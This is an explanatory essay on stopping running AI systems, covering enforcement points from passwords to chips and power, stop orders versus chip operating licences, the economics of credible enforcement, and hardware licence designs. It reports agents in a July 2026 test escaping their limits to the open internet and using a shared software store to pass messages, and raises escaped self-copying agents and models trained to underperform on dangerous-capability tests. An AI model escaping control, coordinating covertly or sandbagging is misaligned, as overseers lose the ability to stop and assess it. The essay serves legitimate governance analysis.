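# Does credible AI governance need an independent power to halt AI systems through their hardware?

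## Where a running AI system can be stopped, and by whom

AI governance is the body of laws, public agencies and company rules that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the worst case, it requires stopping a running system, perhaps against the wishes of the company that earns money from it. The question is whether rules for advanced AI can be credible if no body independent of the developers can halt AI systems, or set conditions on their running, through the chips they run on. Some people want the stop built into the hardware because they have little confidence in orders that depend on the cooperation of the company or the AI system. Others think courts, regulators, licences and liability can control AI as they do other dangerous industries, and that a hardware switch would create its own dangers. Judging between these views requires knowing what a running AI system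 physically consists of and who controls each part.

### How an agent runs

The core of an AI system is a model, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers work through enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the numbers after each mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Once training ends, the weights are in effect a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model to get outputs, which is called inference. Most leading developers keep their weights private and answer customers' requests over the internet. Others release "open-weight" models,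 whose weights anyone can download.

A model by itself only produces output, mostly text. Engineers surround it with ordinary software, called the "harness", so that it can carry out tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the popular definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. To search the literature, for example, the model writes a short structured request with the name of the tool and the search terms. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. In response to such requests, the harness can also run code, operate a web browser, change files, call another company's service or start further agents, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build agents.

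When a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the account password sends the email. The legal scholar Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a model's refusal to shut down therefore has no effect until the program acts on it, and that people can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection. The argument is sound as long as the limits around the program hold. Those limits are also software, and in July 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI got past theirs and reached the open internet.

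Suppose a medical supply wholesaler uses an AI agent for its purchasing. The model belongs to an AI company and runs on AI chips in that company's servers. The agent's program runs on an ordinary server the wholesaler rents from a cloud firm, and it holds the passwords to the wholesaler's email, bank account and suppliers' ordering pages. Both sets of machines draw electricity from a utility. One morning the agent orders pallets of surgical gloves instead of boxes, buying a few years' worth from three suppliers. It pays a deposit to one of them and emails two hospitals to say that other deliveries will be late. An employee notices at eleven o'clock, when the agent is already ordering syringes.

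### Six places to intervene

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt such a system. They are its enforcement points, and no single party controls them all.

The AI company can stop the model from generating anything further, so the model never writes the order for syringes. But the program can still carry out any requests the model sent it a few seconds earlier.

The wholesaler controls the next point, the interfaces through which the program reaches tools and services. It can revoke the bank password and leave everything else alone, which makes this the most precise of the stops, but also one of the easiest to get around. The program may try again, pick a different tool or take a different route. A harness normally handles recovery from failures, so this requires no cunning. A well-built harness treats a closed ordering page as an error to work around, and the agent could write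 to the supplier's sales desk instead.

Shutting down the program's server is more thorough, and either the wholesaler or the cloud firm can do it. This stops that copy of the program, but the model keeps running for its other users, and anyone with a backup and the passwords can restart the program on another machine.

The AI company can also take down the servers on which the model runs. Unlike the previous stop, this one keeps the model from answering but leaves the wholesaler's program running, along with any tool calls in its queue. It is also far more disruptive, because all the other customers of those servers lose the model too.

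Below those servers are the chips, and withholding them stops any model that depends on them, whatever the software is doing. Perez says the chip maker or a regulator typically controls this layer, but for now they mostly control purchases. Export controls govern who may acquire a chip but don't stop one already in use. A mechanism for stopping a running chip would have to be built into the chip itself. Even that would not completely stop the wholesaler's agent, because its program runs on a rented server that needs no AI chips and could still send the last few requests.

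The remaining option is to cut the electricity, which the utility or the data centre's operator can do. This stops everything on the affected machines, and investigators might lose the logs they would need to find out what the agent did. Cutting power is simple on a small scale. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), but he thought doing it worldwide was almost impossible. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly call it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that is confined to data centres. They are unsure that any method would work on one that has spread across personal computers, and they list switching off parts of the grid and electromagnetic weapons among the options for further research.

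None of the six stops recovers the gloves. The suppliers have the orders, one of them has the deposit, and the hospitals have read their emails and may have started rearranging operations. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, because messages, payments, orders and altered records remain after a halt at any site, and somebody has to undo them one by one, if they can be undone at all. A stop only limits further damage, whether it uses a switch in the chip or a revoked password, and neither can prevent a harm that is complete within seconds.

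The list is also incomplete. In the July incident, the agents used a shared store of software components as a message board, and Perez treats that channel as another place where someone could have intervened.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls the party with technical control at a given level the "intervention owner", which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In the wholesaler's case there are at least four intervention owners: the wholesaler, the cloud firm, the AI company and the utility. Each can act narrowly or broadly, on one chip or a whole data centre, on one internet address or many. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that ends the incident. Blocking the account may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge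 may require several broad measures at once, and coordination between firms that have never dealt with each other.

By that standard, changing the bank password and stopping the program's server would be enough to deal with an order of gloves, and nobody would need to intervene at the chips. The lower levels become relevant when the people in charge of the upper ones cannot act or do not want to.

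Open-weight models bring that situation closer. If the wholesaler had downloaded the weights and ran them on its own chips, the AI company could not switch the model off, because the wholesaler would control the model, the servers and the passwords. An outsider who wanted to stop the agent without the wholesaler's help could still ask the cloud firm that hosts the program, but the wholesaler could restart the program on its own machine. The outsider would then have to act through the chips, their electricity supply, or whoever runs the services the agent uses. Barnett and colleagues expect it to be very hard to prevent the use of powerful weights once they are public.

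Existing law mostly covers the upper levels. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. No instrument in force names the servers, the chips or the power supply as a place to stop one.

### Training, use, sale and supply

Stopping the purchasing agent means halting inference. When politicians and campaigners talk of "halting AI", they often mean other measures, and each measure leaves different things running.

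Halting training prevents new models from being built but does not stop existing ones from running. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat the abilities to restrict training, inference and post-training (the further refinement of a model after its main training) as separate capacities. If a dangerous system already exists, they argue, governments have to concentrate on inference. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered both training and existing models, since its "full shutdown" included the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. A company's own pause can be much narrower. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. It suspended the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls but continued developing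 the model.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawing a model stops its supply, and a recall can extend to disabling products already in use. But the provider has to carry out these measures, and it still has the technical means to run the model for its own research if it keeps the weights. Copies that others have downloaded also continue to work.

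Controls on who may buy chips come earliest in the chain. They can keep a country or a company from assembling enough compute to train or run a large model, but they would have made no difference to the wholesaler at eleven o'clock.

### Orders and licences

When an AI system is stopped by order, it runs until someone in authority gives the order and someone else obeys. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, sets out a fairly complete procedure for this. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a serious incident has occurred and orders the company to respond in proportion, for example by stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending one account or shutting the system down. In every case the company itself carries out the order, preserves the model weights and operating data, and confirms that it has complied.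 The department then checks by audit or inspection. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider and may go to a federal appeals court, but the request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. A company that defies the order can be fined up to $20 million a day.

Under an operating licence, an AI system stops unless someone renews its permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) argues for this arrangement on engineering grounds, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection, whereas a licence can run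 out without a signal.

Stopping a system by letting its licence expire takes time. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that must receive a message from the authorities every minute. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down legitimate users. With three days left on its licence, the wholesaler's agent could keep ordering gloves until Thursday, while a one-minute licence would turn every network fault into an outage. Licences work well against a system that hides or an operator who will not comply, but they work poorly against sudden harm unless they are very short. Stopping sudden harm still requires a stop order or an employee with the password.

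Changing the default also changes who benefits from delay. A system keeps running while a regulator hesitates to issue a stop order, but it stops if the regulator hesitates to renew its licence. Perez sees this as a partial answer to a weakness of current law, which often lets the regulated firm judge whether the threshold for intervention has been reached. How well it addresses that weakness depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

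### Two kinds of independence

A stop can be independent in two senses. It is technically independent if it works without relying on the AI system or its operator's software. It is institutionally independent if the body that controls it does not answer to the developer or take day-to-day orders from a government.

If the chips running the wholesaler's model needed a weekly licence and a government minister held the only key, the minister could stop them by declining to renew it, whatever the AI company's engineers or the model itself tried. Technically, that is as independent as a stop can be. But the minister could also withhold the licence because the company had offended the government, or renew it despite a clear danger because an election was near. Giving the key to the chip's manufacturer would replace the political motive with a commercial one, since the AI company is its customer.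 The circuit would work equally well for any keyholder, and Petrie expressly leaves open who should authorise the chips. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates, and suggests that several parties might have to act together to use the keys.

By contrast, a judge who orders the AI company to stop serving the model may be independent of both the company and the minister, but the order takes effect only when the company's own staff enter the commands. In June 2026, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Neither the decision nor its execution was independent, because the executive issued the directive and Anthropic carried it out, by withdrawing the models from everyone.

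Perez thinks one body can hold the authority to stop an AI system while another holds the technical means. A regulator can order a private firm to use a control that the law requires the firm to maintain. Whether that is enough depends on whether the firm obeys when doing so is expensive, and Vermeer was not hopeful. He considers the local switch trivial to build, but he told Hall that even for a company that had one, "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch."

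## What makes a power to halt credible

A rule is credible to the degree that the public, rival states and the people it governs expect the authorities to enforce it when breaking it is advantageous. A government can have the legal power and technical means to halt an AI system without anyone believing it will use them.

Suppose an AI company must take a model offline whenever a regulator orders it to. The order is credible if five things hold. Someone outside the company has to notice that the model is still running. The regulator needs the means to stop the model or punish the company. It has to be willing to use them, even if doing so seriously harms its own interests. It has to act before the harm from the model is complete. And it has to leave the company alone when there is no cause to intervene, because otherwise the company gains nothing by obeying.

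The first four conditions must all hold. If the company thinks each has an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 percent. A perfect switch would make the regulator's ability to act certain, but would raise that chance only to about 51 percent.

### The developer's sum

The economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. According to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time and resources. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the chance of conviction and U the value the offender puts on money, the expected utility is

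p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a company that values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − p × f. If obeying brings in nothing, the company obeys when Y is smaller than p × f. A regulator has to detect the breach and then enforce the rule, so p is the product of two chances, and the company complies if

gain from continuing < chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty

In this version, doubling the chance of enforcement deters as much as doubling the penalty. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained this.

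A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day. If it refused a regulator's order to switch off its main model, the U.S. House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch Act would allow a fine of up to $20 million a day. Even if the maximum fine were certain, the company would still have about $117 million of each day's revenue left after paying it.

Revenue overstates what the company gains by keeping the model running, because halting it would save chips and electricity. The fine would outweigh the remaining gain only if those savings exceeded 85 percent of revenue, or about 93 percent if the company saw only an even chance of having to pay. A different bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would be about ten minutes' revenue for the company in this example, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier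 AI* judged it "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies".

The result changes if the company has other products. Suppose the halted model brings in a fifth of revenue, about $27 million a day, and costs half of that to run. The company then gains less than $14 million a day by continuing, so the $20 million fine deters it if it sees at least a 70 percent chance of paying. But customers who leave during a halt may never return, so a day's halt can cost the company more than that day's revenue.

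The sum also counts only the daily fine. The bill would let the government seek a federal court order, and a company that ignored it would risk being held in contempt. A judge could then impose further fines and jail the executives responsible until they complied. An executive who was willing to let the company pay $20 million a day might still comply to avoid jail. The company could also lose licences, government contracts or access to a foreign market. If all its revenue depended on the model, thirty days of defiance would leave it with about $3.5 billion after fines, before running costs. A one-in-four chance of losing $15 billion of future business would outweigh that, because the expected loss is $3.75 billion.

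Executives don't think only about money, either. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how agencies get businesses to obey the law, draws on Braithwaite's many interviews with executives and his observation of inspections. Executives of large corporations cared deeply about bad publicity even when it did little damage to profits. Nursing homes often agreed to expensive changes simply because the law required them, in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. This is good evidence that a calculation based on fines underestimates how willing companies are to obey the law. But switching off a company's main product is a much greater sacrifice than improving a nursing home, and the interviews can't show how many executives would make it.

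### Whether the authority will act

How likely a regulator is to carry out a threatened halt depends partly on how much the halt would harm the regulator's own interests. A halt is often a threat that the regulator would prefer not to carry out, because hospitals, banks and the government's own offices may depend on the model and would be cut off too. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such threats and pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in avoiding the punishment. A company that foresees this will take the threat less seriously from the start.

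Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent can depend on being able to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A bank's time lock works the same way, because threatening the manager is pointless if the manager can't open the vault. But Schelling noted that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A developer facing an automatic halt would similarly lobby whoever could change the rule, so an operating licence works like a time lock only if a minister can't renew it with a phone call.

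Schelling also advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement in carrying out a threat, and tying the threat to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one. For AI, this favours triggers that an outsider can check, such as a refused inspection or a missing attestation (a chip's signed report on its own state), over a test such as whether a system poses a "serious danger", which lawyers can argue about for weeks. But a fixed trigger will sometimes halt a harmless system.

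Developers can also wear a rule down gradually. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes a child whose parents forbid going in the water. The child sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight. A developer might file a safety report a week late, then run a forbidden model "only for testing", then let a few customers try it. No regulator would shut down a data centre over a late report, and each later step is only slightly worse than the one before.

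Ayres and Braithwaite recommend giving regulators a range of sanctions, which they draw as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, and most regulatory action takes place there. If persuasion fails, the regulator can move up to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, so broadcasters have little reason to fear it. A hardware stop that could only switch off a whole data centre would have the same problem. If it could also slow a few hundred chips for a day, a regulator might use it.

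Ayres and Braithwaite also think that persuasion works better when a regulator holds a severe sanction in reserve. In a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found some they called "benign big guns", which could take over banks or close broadcasters but hardly ever did. The data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved more than others. Reputation may even substitute for power to some extent. British water inspectors, whose fines were trivial, relied on making prosecution sound terrible, though Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in the more litigious United States. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* has since rejected the benign big gun as a general theory, because nonviolent movements against governments succeed more often than armed ones. That objection concerns violence as the ultimate sanction,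 so it has little bearing on a regulator that switches off servers.

### Delay, and how a halt differs from a fine

Making someone stop, which Schelling calls "compellence", is harder than deterring them from starting. An army can deter an advance by laying a minefield and waiting. To compel a retreat, it has to make the first move and set a deadline that is long enough for the opponent to comply, but not so long that the opponent doesn't need to. A stop order is an attempt at compellence. An operating licence is closer to deterrence, because the company knows in advance what will happen if it fails to qualify, and the regulator only has to wait.

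Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a rational firm often does better by negotiating than by complying at once, because negotiating postpones the costs of compliance and may win concessions. Penalties that grow until the firm complies can remove this advantage. The House bill provides for a daily fine, but the government could impose it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

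A halt ends a company's gain from continuing, whereas a fine charges the company for it. Suppose that continuing is worth $100 million a day and the company hopes to go on for a year. If it is certain to be fined $20 million a day, it still comes out about $29 billion ahead. If it is certain to be halted, it makes $3 billion when the halt comes after thirty days and $100 million when it comes after one.

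Even with the one-day halt, the company makes more than it would by obeying. If a halt is all it risks, it loses nothing by defying the order until the halt arrives. To deter defiance, the regulator has to add a penalty. With p again standing for the chance of detection times the chance of enforcement, the company obeys if

p × gain until the halt + (1 − p) × gain over the whole year < p × penalty

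If p is 80 percent and the halt takes thirty days, the left side is $9.7 billion, and the penalty must exceed $12 billion. Shortening the delay to one day reduces the left side to $7.4 billion. Making the halt certain reduces it to $3 billion, even with the thirty-day delay. In this example, certainty affects the company's incentives more than speed does, though speed matters more to anyone the model is harming in the meantime.

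### Why the power must have limits

A threat also has to include a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes they won't be shot if they stop. A developer that expects a halt whatever it does has no reason to obey and a strong incentive to hide its chips or move them abroad.

This creates what *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise less so. The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much the promise matters. Hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded a few hundred dollars for each. The threat was highly credible, since they had already carried it out, but many victims doubted that paying would get their files back, and only about 300 had paid after a week. A switch that an official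 can use at any moment has a similar weakness, because it strengthens the threat but gives developers less reason to trust the promise.

The best-known historical case for strengthening a power by limiting it comes from English public finance. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but then refused to repay the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the king could borrow so little because he was free to break such agreements. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the interest rate the government paid fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to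 3 percent in the 1730s. The government could now finance a major war because lenders believed it would repay them.

The comparison suggests that developers would more readily accept a power to halt if its holder needed the consent of others and answered to independent judges. But *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that whether giving several parties a veto makes a government's promises more credible depends on how partisan interests divide the society. Parliament protected lenders because it represented people with wealth. A veto over halting AI might be held by people who oppose any halt, or by people who don't mind a groundless one. Getting consent also takes time, so requiring it can delay a justified halt as well as block an unjustified one.

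### Where the sum fails

Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the total loss to society, which meant asking "how many offenses should be permitted". That question makes sense for parking violations and even for theft, where catching the last offender would cost more than it saved. It makes much less sense when a single offence could do enormous, irreversible harm, because the penalty comes too late to help and can't exceed what the company owns. A company worth $200 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $200 billion.

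The formula also assumes that the company can obey. Someone may have stolen the model weights, or an agent may have copied itself to machines that the company doesn't control. A larger fine might have made the company more careful beforehand, but it can't recover the copies. Schelling's point that a threat must offer a choice applies here too, since the company can no longer choose to comply.

It isn't obvious how penalties would deter the AI system either. It has no bank account or career to lose, and jailing an executive doesn't stop a running program. Ayres and Braithwaite considered a milder version of this problem, in which companies don't respond rationally to penalties, and concluded that the law must be able to incapacitate as well as deter. For a company, that means revoking its licence to operate. If an AI system has escaped its operator, someone has to cut off its access to computers,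 which requires finding and controlling the machines.

### What the dispute turns on

The value of a hardware stop depends largely on how companies respond to orders that hurt them. If the threat of contempt charges, jail and lost markets makes them obey within hours, regulators can already halt a model effectively, and a switch in the chips would add a risk of misuse for little benefit. If companies bargain for months while the model keeps running, the switch could stop it sooner and with more certainty.

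Better incentives don't help when a company has lost control of its system. How much that case matters depends on how good AI systems become at evading the people who run them, and on whether an escaped system would need chips that have a halt switch. A switch in new data-centre chips would not stop copies running on older machines.

Even a switch that works perfectly needs an independent institution to control it. People who agree on everything a chip can do may still disagree about whether such an institution is possible. Those who doubt it can argue that ordinary courts, though slow, at least make abuse difficult.

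A developer also loses far more by stopping alone, because its customers go elsewhere, than by stopping when everyone does. Companies and governments may therefore accept a halt only if they believe it will bind their competitors too. The two sides disagree about whether inspections and treaties can create that belief or only proof from the chips themselves can.

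## How a stop built into AI chips would work

Most published designs for a hardware stop use an operating licence that an outside authority has to renew. The chip has to recognise a genuine renewal even though its owner, who may want to cheat, handles every message it receives, and it has to reject even a genuine one that the owner has already used.

### One renewal, step by step

An engineer at the AI company switches on one of the chips that run the wholesaler's purchasing model. In the design Petrie published in 2025, the chip's allowance always starts at zero, so it can't compute anything yet. A circuit on the chip generates a long random number, called a nonce, and the company's network sends it to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs a permission for that number and sends it back. The chip checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.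 Each operation uses up one unit, and the chip halts at zero until another permission arrives.

The company can't forge a permission because signing one requires a private key, which the authority keeps secret. The manufacturer permanently wires a mathematically related public key into every chip. The chip can use this key to check a signature, but no one can use it to make one.

In a toy example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the chip's random number is 2. To sign the number, the authority raises it to the power of 7, which gives 128, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 29. The chip raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, the number the chip sent, so the permission is genuine.

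When the allowance runs out, the chip generates a new number, say 5. If the company reuses the old permission, 29 still produces 2, so the chip rejects it. The correct permission is now 14, and only the holder of the private key can work that out.

Anyone could find the private key or try every answer with numbers this small, but real keys are far too large for that. Petrie's design also uses arithmetic based on elliptic curves instead, though the two keys play the same roles. Its random numbers are 128 binary digits long. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one is about one in ten trillion trillion.

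Under this arrangement, a thief who had the private key could license any chip indefinitely. If the authority lost every copy of the key, all the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and splitting control among several holders.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described an earlier design that used serial numbers instead of random numbers to prevent licences from being reused. Each licence contains a serial number, the identity of a single chip and the number of clock cycles, or basic ticks of the processor, that it allows. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion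 cycles a second.

Serial numbers let the authority send licences in advance, which suits a data centre with no internet connection. But the owner can also save up licences and keep running the chips after the authority stops issuing more. Petrie proposes requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. The chip also needs secure memory to record which licences it has used, and that memory may hold only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip had room for a hundred entries and a working life of five years, each licence would need to last about eighteen days.

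### Where to put the check

*Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require an operating licence, it would check that too, and it would block the chip if either check failed. One attraction is that owners would have to install the repair when engineers find a security flaw. CNAS pointed out that Apple already used similar technology to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and that Google used it to confirm remotely that nobody had compromised the chips in its data centres.

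Petrie's 2024 design needed no new module. The manufacturer would add the licence check to the firmware, so it could also update chips it had already sold. This works only if the chip rejects unsigned firmware, can't go back to an older version, and has some memory that the owner can't easily change. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100, then one of the leading AI chips, met all three requirements. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

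The much more ambitious 2025 design replaces the single check for the whole chip with thousands of small "security blocks", each with its own random numbers and allowance. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. If even a few blocks lack a licence, the chip's results are faulty, so disabling one check achieves nothing. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

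That redundancy has drawbacks beyond the space it takes up on the chip. Each renewal sends out about ten kilobytes of random-looking data, which may worry operators of data centres meant to be cut off from the outside world. A design error in the blocks could stop lawful users' chips from working. Because the blocks are part of the circuit, they can only go into new chips.

All of these designs can turn a chip on or off, but they don't distinguish between its uses. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular model weights or approved tasks.

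In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such distinctions. They would put a second chip, the "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and everything it communicates with, and enclose both in a casing meant to resist tampering. All data would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could apply rules based on the computation being run. It might let small jobs run freely but require a licence for any computation above a certain size. It could also stop a training run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. However, Petrie and colleagues concede that developers might train a model to do badly on the test, and that nobody knows how to rule this out reliably.

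The rules can change after the chip leaves the factory. For example, the guarantee processor might block the chip unless its owner installs an update every three months. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection, so that governments that distrust each other can check it for hidden functions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly because different parties may need to design and make them.

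*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the security blocks and the guarantee processor with a cheaper option, which is to adapt the counters that H100 chips already use to record their own activity. Nvidia intended those counters for finding faults, so they are the weakest of the three options against a dishonest owner. The guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but the whole mechanism depends on that one part, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and save the guarantee processor for international agreements.

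Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a properly protected security block. That may be right, but even at three times the size, ten thousand blocks would take up only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

### What a chip can prove about itself

In attestation, the chip signs a report on its state, such as which firmware it is running. It signs with its own private key, which the manufacturer gave it, and a regulator can check the signature against the manufacturer's record of public keys. An owner could use such a report to prove that a chip has the licensing firmware and can't return to an older version.

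An authority can make licence renewal depend on attestation, which doesn't stop a chip by itself. It might refuse a new licence to any chip that hasn't sent a valid report that week. The reports could eventually cover more than firmware. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, they could show how much compute a developer used and let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. For now the technology is better suited to single chips. Ansari notes that the H100 version did not cover work spread over many chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. Ansari adds that Nvidia had indicated it would add wider support in a later generation.

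Location checks address a different problem, which is that chips can be moved after an inspection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering regular messages, or "pings", from servers in known places. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal has to go both ways. That range includes Malaysia but not mainland China. An answer after 20 milliseconds proves only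 that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, which includes part of southern China, so a slow connection can make an honest owner look suspicious.

Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines location checks with attestation and licences, so that a chip disables itself if someone moves it to a forbidden place, tampers with it or lets its licence expire. This is meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to achieve perfect security. Location checks would help little against the wholesaler's agent, because its chips are where they are supposed to be.

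### How long a licence should last

If licences last fourteen days and chips renew at the last moment, a refusal to renew can take up to fourteen days to stop a particular chip. If the renewal dates are evenly spread, half the chips stop within a week. With hourly licences, all of them stop within an hour.

Under hourly licences, a four-hour network failure would stop every chip it affected, even if the owners had done nothing wrong. Under fourteen-day licences, it would stop only the chips due for renewal in those four hours, or about 1.2 percent. If a developer were training a model on 10,000 chips, about 119 would still stop, and that could interrupt the whole run because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

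Owners can protect themselves by renewing early. If a chip gets a new fourteen-day licence every week, it always has at least seven days left, so a network failure of up to a week does no harm. But the chip can also run for at least seven days after the authority refuses to renew its licence. Under any schedule, if lawful users are certain to survive an interruption of a given length, withholding a licence can't stop an unlawful user for at least that long.

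For a long outage, Petrie suggests sending the permissions another way, such as by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data centre. Short licences also burden the authority. A million chips would need 24 million renewals a day if licences lasted an hour, but only about 71,000 if they lasted fourteen days. In the design with 10,000 security blocks per chip, each block needs its own permission, so hourly licences would require 240 billion signatures a day.

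A fourteen-day licence can also be either an allowance of work or a calendar deadline. Petrie's designs count work, so an idle chip doesn't use up its allowance, though it loses any remaining allowance when someone turns it off. A calendar deadline passes even when the chip is idle, but the chip needs a reliable clock that the owner can't set back.

Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable, so that an authority could allow three months in quiet times and much less in a crisis. But if the shorter interval reaches the chip through an update, an owner who refuses the update can keep using the chip until the old deadline, which may be almost three months away. An authority that might one day need to stop an uncooperative owner within a day would therefore have to require daily licences beforehand, when there seems to be no reason for the inconvenience.

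The authority could instead set different licence lengths for different owners. A university with a few dozen chips might get a three-month licence, while a company training the most powerful models might get a one-day licence. The authority could also withhold renewals from only one data centre. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping.

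### How close the designs are to use

Ansari reviewed the published research on twenty ways of governing AI through compute and rated how close each was to use. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspections, export controls, closing a cloud customer's account |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, attestation using existing commercial technology |
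| Requires R&D | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype | Embedded off-switches, remote disablement, flexible guarantees |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product | Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start |

Most of the mechanisms a regulator could use soonest monitor chips or control access to them, while those that could stop a chip against its owner's wishes are mostly still only proposals. Ansari rated the mechanisms using public documents and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so the ratings could miss unpublished work at chip companies. The ratings also mostly leave out political obstacles, except in the case of remote disablement, which Ansari considers politically speculative because states would resent another country's power to switch off their chips.

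CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between eighteen months and four years to build the necessary security into chips. Ansari adds another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work began in January 2027, hardware stops would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. No working prototype existed by mid-2025, the optimistic end of the CNAS estimate. But the estimate assumed a serious effort, which companies had little reason to make, so the lack of a prototype doesn't show that it was wrong.

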